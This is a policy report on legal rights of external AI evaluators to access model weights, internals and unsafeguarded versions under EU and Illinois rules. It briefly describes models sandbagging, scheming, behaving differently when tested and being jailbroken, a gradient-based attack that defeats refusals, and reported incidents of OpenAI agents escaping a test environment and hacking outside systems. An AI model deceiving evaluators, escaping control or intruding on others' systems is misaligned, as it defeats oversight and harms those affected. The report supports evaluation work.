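# Legal access for AI evaluators to model weights, internals and versions without safeguards

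## What evaluators test and what access means

The companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and increasingly outside evaluators do too. Several governments run institutes to do this testing, and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in it. Legislators have also begun to require outside scrutiny. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

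How much an outside evaluator can learn about a model depends heavily on the access the company gives. Some evaluators can only send the model prompts through an account. Others inspect its internal calculations at the company's offices or test a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. Statutes, codes and contracts determine which kind of access an evaluator gets and what happens when the company declines to give it.

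The developer is the company that trains a model (EU law calls it the provider). An external evaluator is any person or body outside that company that tests the model, whether private or appointed by a government. Strictly speaking, an access right is a claim, enforceable by a court or regulator, to use, inspect or modify the model, which excludes offers that the developer is free to withdraw.

### How a model produces an answer

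A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models, is usually a large language model, which is a neural network that continues text. It consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and software measures the error and computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the error. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process on more text. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model, so developers guard them closely.

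To answer a question, the model carries out a forward pass. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. These pass through many layers, and each layer combines them with its weights to give new numbers, called activations. The last layer yields a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

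*p*(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice of token is. With *T* at 1 and three candidate tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An ordinary user sees only the tokens drawn, not their scores.

Many current models produce reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers often hide this text from ordinary users or show them a summary.

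Developers add two kinds of safeguard to a model. Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen data) that changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Input and output filters are separate classifiers that scan a prompt before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user, without changing the weights. Partly for this reason, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is that network plus its interface, filters and setting. The London defence institute RUSI published their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, with Google's support.

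When a model gives no useful answer to a question about making a pathogen more transmissible, evaluators may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge, has the knowledge but refuses, or was blocked by a filter. They therefore ask for versions without safeguards. These can be the same model with its filters off, or a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not learned to refuse.

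### What evaluators look for

Most testing programmes give priority to dangerous capabilities. The Illinois act's list of catastrophic risks illustrates the concerns behind these tests. It covers three ways a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A capability test is meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do, so evaluators spend much of their effort on elicitation, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes fine-tuning. A low score after weak elicitation may be a false negative.

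Harmful tendencies differ from capabilities, since a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently, or deliberately underperform (sandbagging), so a good result can misrepresent how the model behaves outside the test.

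Evaluators also test whether a model's safeguards hold by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past refusal training or filters. Hurel and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 across several security-critical domains.

These aims call for different versions of the model. A capability test works best with the safeguards off, whereas a safeguard test needs them on, just as they will be for the public. A test of tendencies should use the model that the developer plans to release, preferably with its full chain of thought. An agreement that promises "access to the model" without naming a version may therefore support one kind of test but undermine another.

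### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing. Most later writers start from the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. An evaluator might ask the model a thousand questions about virology and score the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says any audit should have at least this access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system without requiring the auditor to understand how the system works internally.

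Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, or limited training functions. A common example is access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities above. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the interface returns log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can enter the harmful answer and calculate its probability from a single pass by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This works only for wordings the evaluator has thought of.

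White-box access is full access to activations, gradients and logits. It allows, for instance, a gradient-based attack. The evaluator keeps the weights fixed and uses the same calculation as in training to find the change to the prompt's wording that would most raise the probability of a harmful reply. The evaluator makes that change and repeats the process until the model stops refusing. With only black-box access, the evaluator would have to guess which change to make at each step.

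The boxes are points on a scale. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) order the levels of access from the model's reply to the logits, and then through the hidden layers one by one from last to first. At each level they train a probe, a small neural network that uses what the auditor can see to predict something about the model, such as whether a reply is a lie. Their lie-detecting probes have between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, while the language models they study have 24 to 72 billion. A separate literature examines how much deeper access adds in practice.

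Authors define grey-box and white-box access differently, which is a problem for a legal text. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as white-box access. A later taxonomy by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classifies it as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places it "outside the box", along with helpful-only models, source code and training data. Hurel and colleagues count the weights and the training data as part of white-box access. If a contract grants "grey-box access" without defining it, the parties can disagree about whether fine-tuning is included. This report follows the narrower usage, in which grey-box access includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and white-box access means full access to the internals, with or without possession of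 the weights.

### Looking inside without taking a copy

An evaluator can do white-box work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. Their table of evaluation techniques lists gradient-based attacks, study of the internals and fine-tuning as possible with this access. Copying the parameters is the only entry that requires unrestricted white-box access.

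Developers can give evaluators structured access through a controlled interface or site. *Structured access* (2022) sketches a simple form, in which the researcher uploads an analysis tool and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes working software that allows more flexible access to models whose weights are already public. A researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or alter, the software turns the code into a graph of interventions, and a remote service carries them out on a shared copy of the model. Evaluators can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit a plant.

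A developer that keeps the weights on its own systems may still expose them, because some results, such as the products of weights and activations, may let a recipient reconstruct parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate the dispute. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a pilot in which a secure enclave (hardware that encrypts data in memory) kept the weights of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from the evaluators and the evaluators' prompts from Google. The pilot ran a benchmark and did not involve inspecting the model's internals. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

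### The model, information about it, and time

Evaluators need information and time as well as deep access to a model. Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of access. Model access is what the evaluator can do with the model. Model information is what the developer discloses about training data, the deployed configuration, internal test results and safety measures. The evaluation time frame is how long the evaluator has. They use these aspects to define three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

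| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries; checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training); helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
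| **Information** | Topics included in and excluded from training; standing instructions to the model; assertions about internal tests; the safeguards and how well they perform | Configuration of tools and data sources; sampling settings; detailed testing methods | Breakdown of the datasets; design of the software around the model; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

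AL1 gives more access than its description ("black-box model access and minimal information") suggests, since it includes helpful-only versions and the power to switch off the filters. An evaluator who can't see a model's internals can therefore still test a very revealing version of it. The scheme also has a gap, because it classes selected activations as grey-box access but doesn't include any activations until AL3, which gives full access to them.

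The authors think the levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code for general-purpose AI models: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. The 20 business days also come from the Code, as a period appropriate for most evaluations.

More of one aspect of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Log-probabilities save time because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision. But a team with five days can make little use of many internal reports, and a hidden backdoor is still hard to find by queries alone, even with full knowledge of the training data. Goyal and colleagues would also count the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as aspects of access. They found that these could replace deeper access in some tasks but not in others.

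### A power, a right and a promise

An evaluator's access may rest on a regulator's power, an auditor's statutory right against the company it audits, or a developer's promise. Similar wording can have quite different force in each case, depending on who decides what it requires and what happens if the company refuses.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request access to a general-purpose model, and a developer that fails to provide it faces fines. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of July 2026 requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission initially decides what is appropriate, because its decision specifies the technical means, the components and the deadline. It can appoint independent experts, who work under the Commission's power and have no power of their own to require access.

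The Illinois act instead requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an auditor each year and, in the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, to give that auditor all materials reasonably necessary to complete the audit. The auditor's access therefore depends on what the audit covers. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's requirements for its safety framework, and a developer could argue that this calls for documents and interviews more than for gradients. The access clause does not mention weights, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards. The attorney general enforces the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it creates no private right of action, so an auditor who is refused access cannot sue under it. The auditor must describe in its report what kind of information it reviewed, so the report may show evidence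 of a refusal.

The legal force of a promise of access depends on the document that contains it. Developers that sign the Code of Practice undertake to give evaluators "appropriate" access, a word also used in the Commission's regulation. Under the Code, the developer first decides what is appropriate, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may disagree. A developer that falls short has a weaker case that it complies with the AI Act. The Code itself gives evaluators no legal claim to access the model.

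Under a private agreement, an evaluator gets only the access it negotiates. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. The terms, according to Goyal and colleagues, set seven questions in advance, barred queries to the main model involved, and let OpenAI redact anything non-public from the report.

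A laboratory's legal position can change within a year, even if its staff and tests stay the same. As the Commission's appointed expert, it may work on weights that the developer had to make available or face a fine. If the same developer later invites it back, it has only the access that the contract gives it.

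## The European Commission's power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand access to general-purpose AI models, which are models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act leaves the details to an implementing regulation, a secondary law that sets out how the Commission will use this power. The Commission adopted that law, Regulation 2026/1755, on 20 July 2026. An industry association and an AI safety group disagree about how much access the Commission needs and whether the regulation goes beyond what the Act allows.

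### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check that the developer complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. To check compliance, the Commission must first request information under Article 91. It may ask for the documentation that the developer must draw up and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request states its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may evaluate the model for compliance only if the information it receives is insufficient.

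An investigation of systemic risk needs no prior request, but it can concern only models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. It may follow a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons for sending it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, lets members prepare alerts on their own initiative, but at least a simple majority of members must support each alert. The AI Office can also investigate without an alert, because Article 92 provides for these investigations "in particular" after an alert, which does not rule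 out others.

Before either kind of evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. Article 92 gives the Board no veto. The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Office can learn from this dialogue what there is to request, and a developer that answers well may avoid an evaluation.

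The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. Under the Commission's regulation, it may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much work the system handles in a given time), as well as specifying the means, components and conditions of access. These requirements matter because a test that needs tens of thousands of answers may fail on a slow connection, even if the developer has formally granted access.

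The developer must provide access without undue delay and within the deadline, for which the regulation sets no minimum or maximum. The Commission may extend the deadline if the developer makes a reasoned request before it expires. There is no procedure for disputing the terms of access before complying. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, raised the lack of such a procedure in the draft and cited the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A company can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, but under the EU treaties it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

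If the developer refuses access, the Commission can open proceedings and send it preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to answer them in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. This period does not postpone the deadline for giving access.

Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The same cap applies to every infringement Article 101 lists, including failure to give access. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower cap, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for developers that deny access.

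To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. When setting the amount, it considers the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer that provides only part of the access the Commission requests, such as queries but not weights, could probably be fined if the Commission was entitled to ask for the rest. The developer could argue that it had not "failed to make available" the model, which is one ground for fines under Article 101. But Article 101 separately allows fines for infringing the Act's relevant provisions, and Article 92 obliges the developer to provide "the access requested".

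A fine punishes a developer for refusing access but does not give the Commission that access. EU regulators often address this with periodic penalty payments, which mount up until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments, but neither the Act nor the draft regulation gave grounds, a procedure or maximum amounts for them, as Uuk (2026) points out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The final regulation does not provide these either. A rich developer could in principle pay a fine and still refuse access, although the Commission could adopt a new decision and start again.

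Under Article 93, the Commission may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer that refuses access makes it harder for the Commission to order those measures. In urgent cases, the regulation also allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. The Commission needs an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to impose them. Refusing access might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still have to show the risk, which is difficult when nobody outside the company has examined the model.

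### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 2(2) of the regulation lists six kinds of access without defining them. In ordinary technical usage they would allow roughly the following.

| Kind of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interfaces (APIs) | Send queries from a program and collect the answers, plus log-probabilities if the interface returns them |
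| Internal access | Use the model as staff do, through the company's own tools |
| Source code | Read the software that trains, runs or filters the model |
| Model weights | Calculate activations and gradients, and in principle train the model further |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version, filters and settings run on the servers |
| Inspecting and modifying system state | Read and change the model's working data during an exchange, such as its standing instructions, memory or activations |

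The list covers black-box, grey-box and white-box access, although the regulation does not use those terms. The regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" means a copy of the weights or only use of them on the developer's servers. The decision could settle this, since it must specify the conditions of access.

After the list, the article adds that access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to ...". AI & Partners called this standard inconsistent because it varies between companies. Evaluators could get more access at a laboratory where many researchers can load the weights than at one where only a small team can. The standard helps the Commission in practice, because a developer can hardly claim that a kind of access is technically impossible if its own staff use it every day. But the article concerns access to the model under evaluation, so it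 is a weak basis for demanding employees' emails or access to the company's other models.

Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so how much of this the Commission can demand depends on the case. If the AI Office wants to check a developer's statement that its public chatbot refuses 99 per cent of questions about nerve agents, queries to the public version would be enough. If it suspects that the model hides abilities during tests, it has a much better case for reading the activations. A demand to alter activations to check a copyright policy would be hard to defend.

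The Commission chooses the objective, so it can widen access by defining the evaluation broadly. But it must state its purpose and reasons in the decision, and a court can assess the demand against them. Article 2(4) has stricter wording, which obliges the developer to give access to the elements of the model that are "necessary" to achieve the Act's objectives. A developer resisting a demand for weights would rely on the word "necessary".

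A further sentence prohibits "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Examples include rate limits, filters that block test prompts, and automatic systems that suspend an account after repeated questions about weapons. "Other" constraints could include contract terms that forbid certain tests. The duty covers obstacles that the decision doesn't mention, which helps evaluators because they often discover obstacles only after they begin. A developer can still argue that a constraint was not material. That argument would probably succeed for a limit that adds an afternoon to a month's work, but not for one that cuts the number of samples by 90%.

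The regulation does not mention versions without safeguards and has no rule on how long access must last. It does allow the Commission to have the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

### The independent experts

The Commission normally invites independent experts to apply through a public call with selection criteria. It may keep a standing list and later appoint people from it without another selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire evaluators through procurement.

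*Consultation Response* (2026), from CCIA Europe, an association of computer, communications and internet companies, expresses concern about appointing evaluators directly from the panel, because the panel also raises the alerts that lead to evaluations. The regulation on the panel addresses only the reverse problem, requiring the Commission to reassign a member's current panel task if work as an evaluator could compromise it. That rule does not prevent a member who voted for an alert from evaluating the same model.

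Experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently and objectively. To judge independence, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also looks at evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and at contracts with the developer concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically excludes an expert, but the expert must remain independent throughout the appointment.

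These criteria are likely to count against the private evaluators who know unreleased models best, because they mostly gain that experience under contracts with developers. Uuk accepted that very few people were qualified and proposed letting evaluators come straight from the industry until August 2028. After that, anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would be ineligible. He also wanted to stop evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after their appointment, in case they wrote favourable reports in the hope of a job.

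The Commission adopted neither the transition nor the later ban, but it did accept his call for declarations of interest, which the draft had lacked. Experts must now declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including the circumstances of close family members. That should cover research grants and free computing power, which the regulation's list of ties leaves out.

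A developer may object to an appointed expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the expert does not meet the criteria, for instance because the expert is advising a competitor. The Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert falls short, and even then it does not have to. The article that sets this standard cites the wrong paragraph for the observations, but its meaning is clear. An objection does not suspend the deadline for access, so a developer that wants the objection settled before giving access has to ask for an extension.

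The Commission can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose independence comes into serious doubt after a change of circumstances. A developer with evidence of either might do better to rely on those grounds, because they do not require the developer to provide unequivocal proof.

### How the March draft changed

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's account, Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the submissions from CCIA Europe and the Future of Life Institute show the main changes.

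| | March draft | July regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Extent of access** | A list of types, up to all levels of employee access | The same types, "appropriate to the objectives"; may go beyond employee access |
| **Speed of access** | "Timely and effective" | Without undue delay and within the deadline in the decision |
| **Experts' earlier contracts** | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
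| **Declaration of interest** | Not required | Required |
| **Objection to an expert** | No formal procedure | Reasoned observations |
| **Answer to preliminary findings** | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| **Reopening a closed case** | "At any time" | Still possible, without those words |

Neither published summary mentions minimum technical requirements or a ban on constraints, so the Commission probably added both after the consultation. These additions favour evaluators. Developers gained the link to the evaluation's objectives and a way to object to experts. The Commission may now also invite a developer to propose other methods for sharing real-time data, after CCIA Europe complained that companies had no say in those methods.

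The Commission only partly granted CCIA Europe's request for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases. It changed the employee standard against the association's wishes. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft's list seemed open-ended, and the final text makes it explicitly so by adding that access "is not limited to" what employees have.

### Does the regulation go further than the Act?

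An implementing regulation cannot give the Commission more power than the Act it implements. The access the Commission can demand therefore depends on Article 92(3), which allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

CCIA Europe argued that the draft granted "unlimited" and disproportionate access. It said any access should be a last resort after requests for documents, and should start with API access because other methods risk exposing trade secrets. It also cited Article 78(2), under which authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work. It said employee-level access went far beyond similar EU laws and would set a dangerous precedent.

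The wording of Article 92(3) gives little support to a fixed order, since it joins APIs and other means with "or" and does not require the Commission to try one before the other. CCIA Europe's quotation from the provision also leaves out its last three words, "including source code". Source code is among the most sensitive things a developer owns, so the legislators plainly had more than queries in mind. The provision does not mention weights, but it gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and it is hard to argue that the weights are not part of that model. Hosting infrastructure is less clearly covered, since the servers are not the model, although they could count as a "technical means" of reaching it.

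The last-resort argument is correct only for compliance evaluations, which require the Commission to first ask for information and find it insufficient. Investigations of systemic risk have no such condition, as CCIA Europe acknowledges in its own summary of Article 92.

The association's best argument rests on the strict necessity requirement in Article 78(2) of the Act. The Commission chose the looser word "appropriate" over "necessary and proportionate", which AI & Partners had suggested, but the regulation ranks below the Act and so cannot relax Article 78(2). That article covers requests for "data", and it is debatable whether a request for access to a model counts as one. If it does, the Commission would have to explain in each decision why a less intrusive method would be insufficient. In many cases the facts would then lead it to seek API access first, though no general rule would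 require this.

Uuk defended the list as clarifying what the Act already allows. He argued that testing through an API cannot detect some systemic risks. His main example was METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR reported that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. Uuk added that an explicit list would reduce the risk of long legal battles.

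The example supports deeper access than METR had, but not necessarily access to weights. Uuk himself wrote that finding deliberate underperformance would have required a view of the model's internal reasoning. A full chain of thought, which a developer can supply through an API, might have provided much of that. A method's usefulness cannot extend the Commission's legal power, but it does affect what counts as "appropriate". If queries cannot reveal the risk under investigation, they are not an appropriate means of investigating it, and the Commission has a good case under the Act for going further. The list shows developers what the Commission believes it may demand, but a court could still disagree, so litigation remains possible.

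Under this wording, the Commission can probably obtain weights and internal access if it gives specific reasons. A decision that demanded access to everything employees can see, without connecting each element to the purpose of the evaluation, would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

CCIA Europe has a stronger case against interim measures. It argued that EU law provides for them only against AI systems, the products built on models, and not against the models. Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly empower the Commission to order interim measures, although Article 93 allows it to restrict a model's availability. Uuk strongly supported the provision on interim measures because failures in a model can spread quickly to the many products that depend on it. The Commission kept the provision.

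### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, one year after the developers' obligations, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. PPC Land notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

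The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests were the first use of the new powers and concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

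In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The following month, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had sent both companies information requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to the summary in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Virkkunen said that the requests covered external evaluation, among other things. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies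 to models that escape from a test environment.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model for compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Inadequate answers to the formal requests would meet this condition, but insufficient voluntary documents alone would not. Inadequate answers may therefore be all the Commission still needs before it can demand access to these companies' models to assess compliance. It could open a systemic-risk investigation without waiting for the answers.

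By early December 2026, no access decision had become public. The Commission may have adopted one without announcing it, since the regulation does not require it to publish access decisions or evaluation results. Uuk had asked for public summaries of the findings, with trade secrets removed, but the final text does not provide for them.

Staffing may also slow the first evaluation. Christoph described the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cited the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

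Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). She considers access necessary but warns that developers still largely decide what counts as safe and when testing can stop, and do not have to disclose those choices.

The AI Office is studying a similar arrangement, in which independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on these "embedded evaluations". Topics include how to resolve disputes about an evaluation's scope and what access would be appropriate, for example to internal-only models, training data and records of internal use.

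## What the EU Code of Practice promises private evaluators

Article 92 gives access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. A private laboratory that wants to test a model before release needs the developer's consent, and the Code of Practice is the main European text on what developers should offer. The relevant promises are in its Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text in full.

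Appendix 3.4 of the chapter lists what any evaluation team, including the developer's own, should receive. Under Appendix 3.5, developers that sign the Code must also bring in outside evaluators and give them the same things. Both appendices apply to the full risk assessment that a developer completes, at a minimum, before placing a model on the market. Lighter tests during development, such as automated ones, do not have to meet these standards.

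### What an evaluation team should receive

Appendix 3.4 promises "adequate access to the model" for the evaluations that the Code requires. This access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits or other raw outputs, chains of thought and other technical details. It also includes access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists".

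The list covers most of what white-box access means, but how much of it a team gets depends on the words "as appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which on its own would entitle every team to gradients, but "as appropriate" limits this to evaluations that need them. For example, a team that uses probes to look for sandbagging has a good claim to activations, but one that only scores answers to virology questions has no good claim to gradients.

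The sentence leaves unclear whether "as appropriate" also limits access to the version with the fewest safeguards. In the context of risk assessment, the glossary defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with limited or no safeguards. Access to "the model" should therefore normally include such a version. The words "if it exists" mean that a developer need not train a helpful-only model specially, but would still have to offer its least restricted version.

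The list mentions neither weights nor fine-tuning. An evaluator can still argue for fine-tuning, because the access must be adequate for evaluations under the whole of Appendix 3. Appendix 3.2 gives fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's full abilities, and requires elicitation in evaluations to be at least as skilled as that of the people who might misuse the model. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of safeguards under pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Appendix 3.5 has outsiders conduct evaluations to the same standards. If their tests need fine-tuning, a developer has a weak case for having its own staff do it and share the results. A copy of the weights is harder to justify, since an evaluator can do all this work on the developer's servers.

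Developers may also consider security when they decide how much access is adequate. They can therefore cite a risk of theft as a reason for less access as well as for stricter precautions.

The remaining promises concern information, time and resources. A team should receive the model's specification (a document describing how it should behave), its standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. It should also have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example. It needs enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineering support to find refusals and bugs that lower the scores, such as a tool crash that makes a model fail a hacking task it has the skill to complete.

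### Outside evaluators before and after release

Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluation for each systemic risk, so a cyber evaluation does not meet the requirement for biological weapons. The Code names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They must also have security procedures and agree to protect any confidential information they need.

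The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. The definition does not forbid payment, and an ordinary fee need not create dependence, but a laboratory that earns most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify. Unlike the Commission's criteria for its own experts, the definition has no look-back period for earlier contracts.

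The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the tests as well as the evaluators' secrets, because a developer that keeps the questions could train the model on them and make later scores meaningless. Evaluators sometimes have reason to give permission, for instance because a test of the public safeguards needs filters that analyse each prompt. But a developer can also make permission a condition of the contract, and an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill may find that hard to refuse. Without records, developers also might not notice an evaluator using an unsafeguarded version for something other than testing.

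A separate provision, Measure 3.5, covers access after release. It requires developers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access and to publish criteria for choosing them.

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions** | Those with the fewest safeguards, arguably only "as appropriate" | The most capable released version and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards |
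| **Reasoning and internals** | Chains of thought, activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate | Chains of thought, if available |
| **Developer's use of test data** | No storage or analysis without permission | Results only for assessing and reducing systemic risk; no training on test data without permission |
| **Retaliation** | No specific rule | No legal or technical retaliation if the evaluator meets five conditions |

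The retaliation rule would stop a developer from suing an evaluator or closing its account over an unwelcome finding. One condition is that the evaluator follows the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release have no such protection under Appendix 3.5, so they must negotiate it.

### How the standard moves

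The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer may achieve this through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Access must serve that purpose, so a developer that gives as much as its rivals may still give too little. Because access must also be necessary, an evaluator who asks for gradients has to explain why less would not be enough.

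Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best "at any given point in time". If two leading developers began to supply log-probabilities and the others came to accept this as the better method, a developer that withheld them would fall below best practice without any change to the Code. The standard can also fall, because it depends on what developers accept. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could use it to agree on which methods they accept as best.

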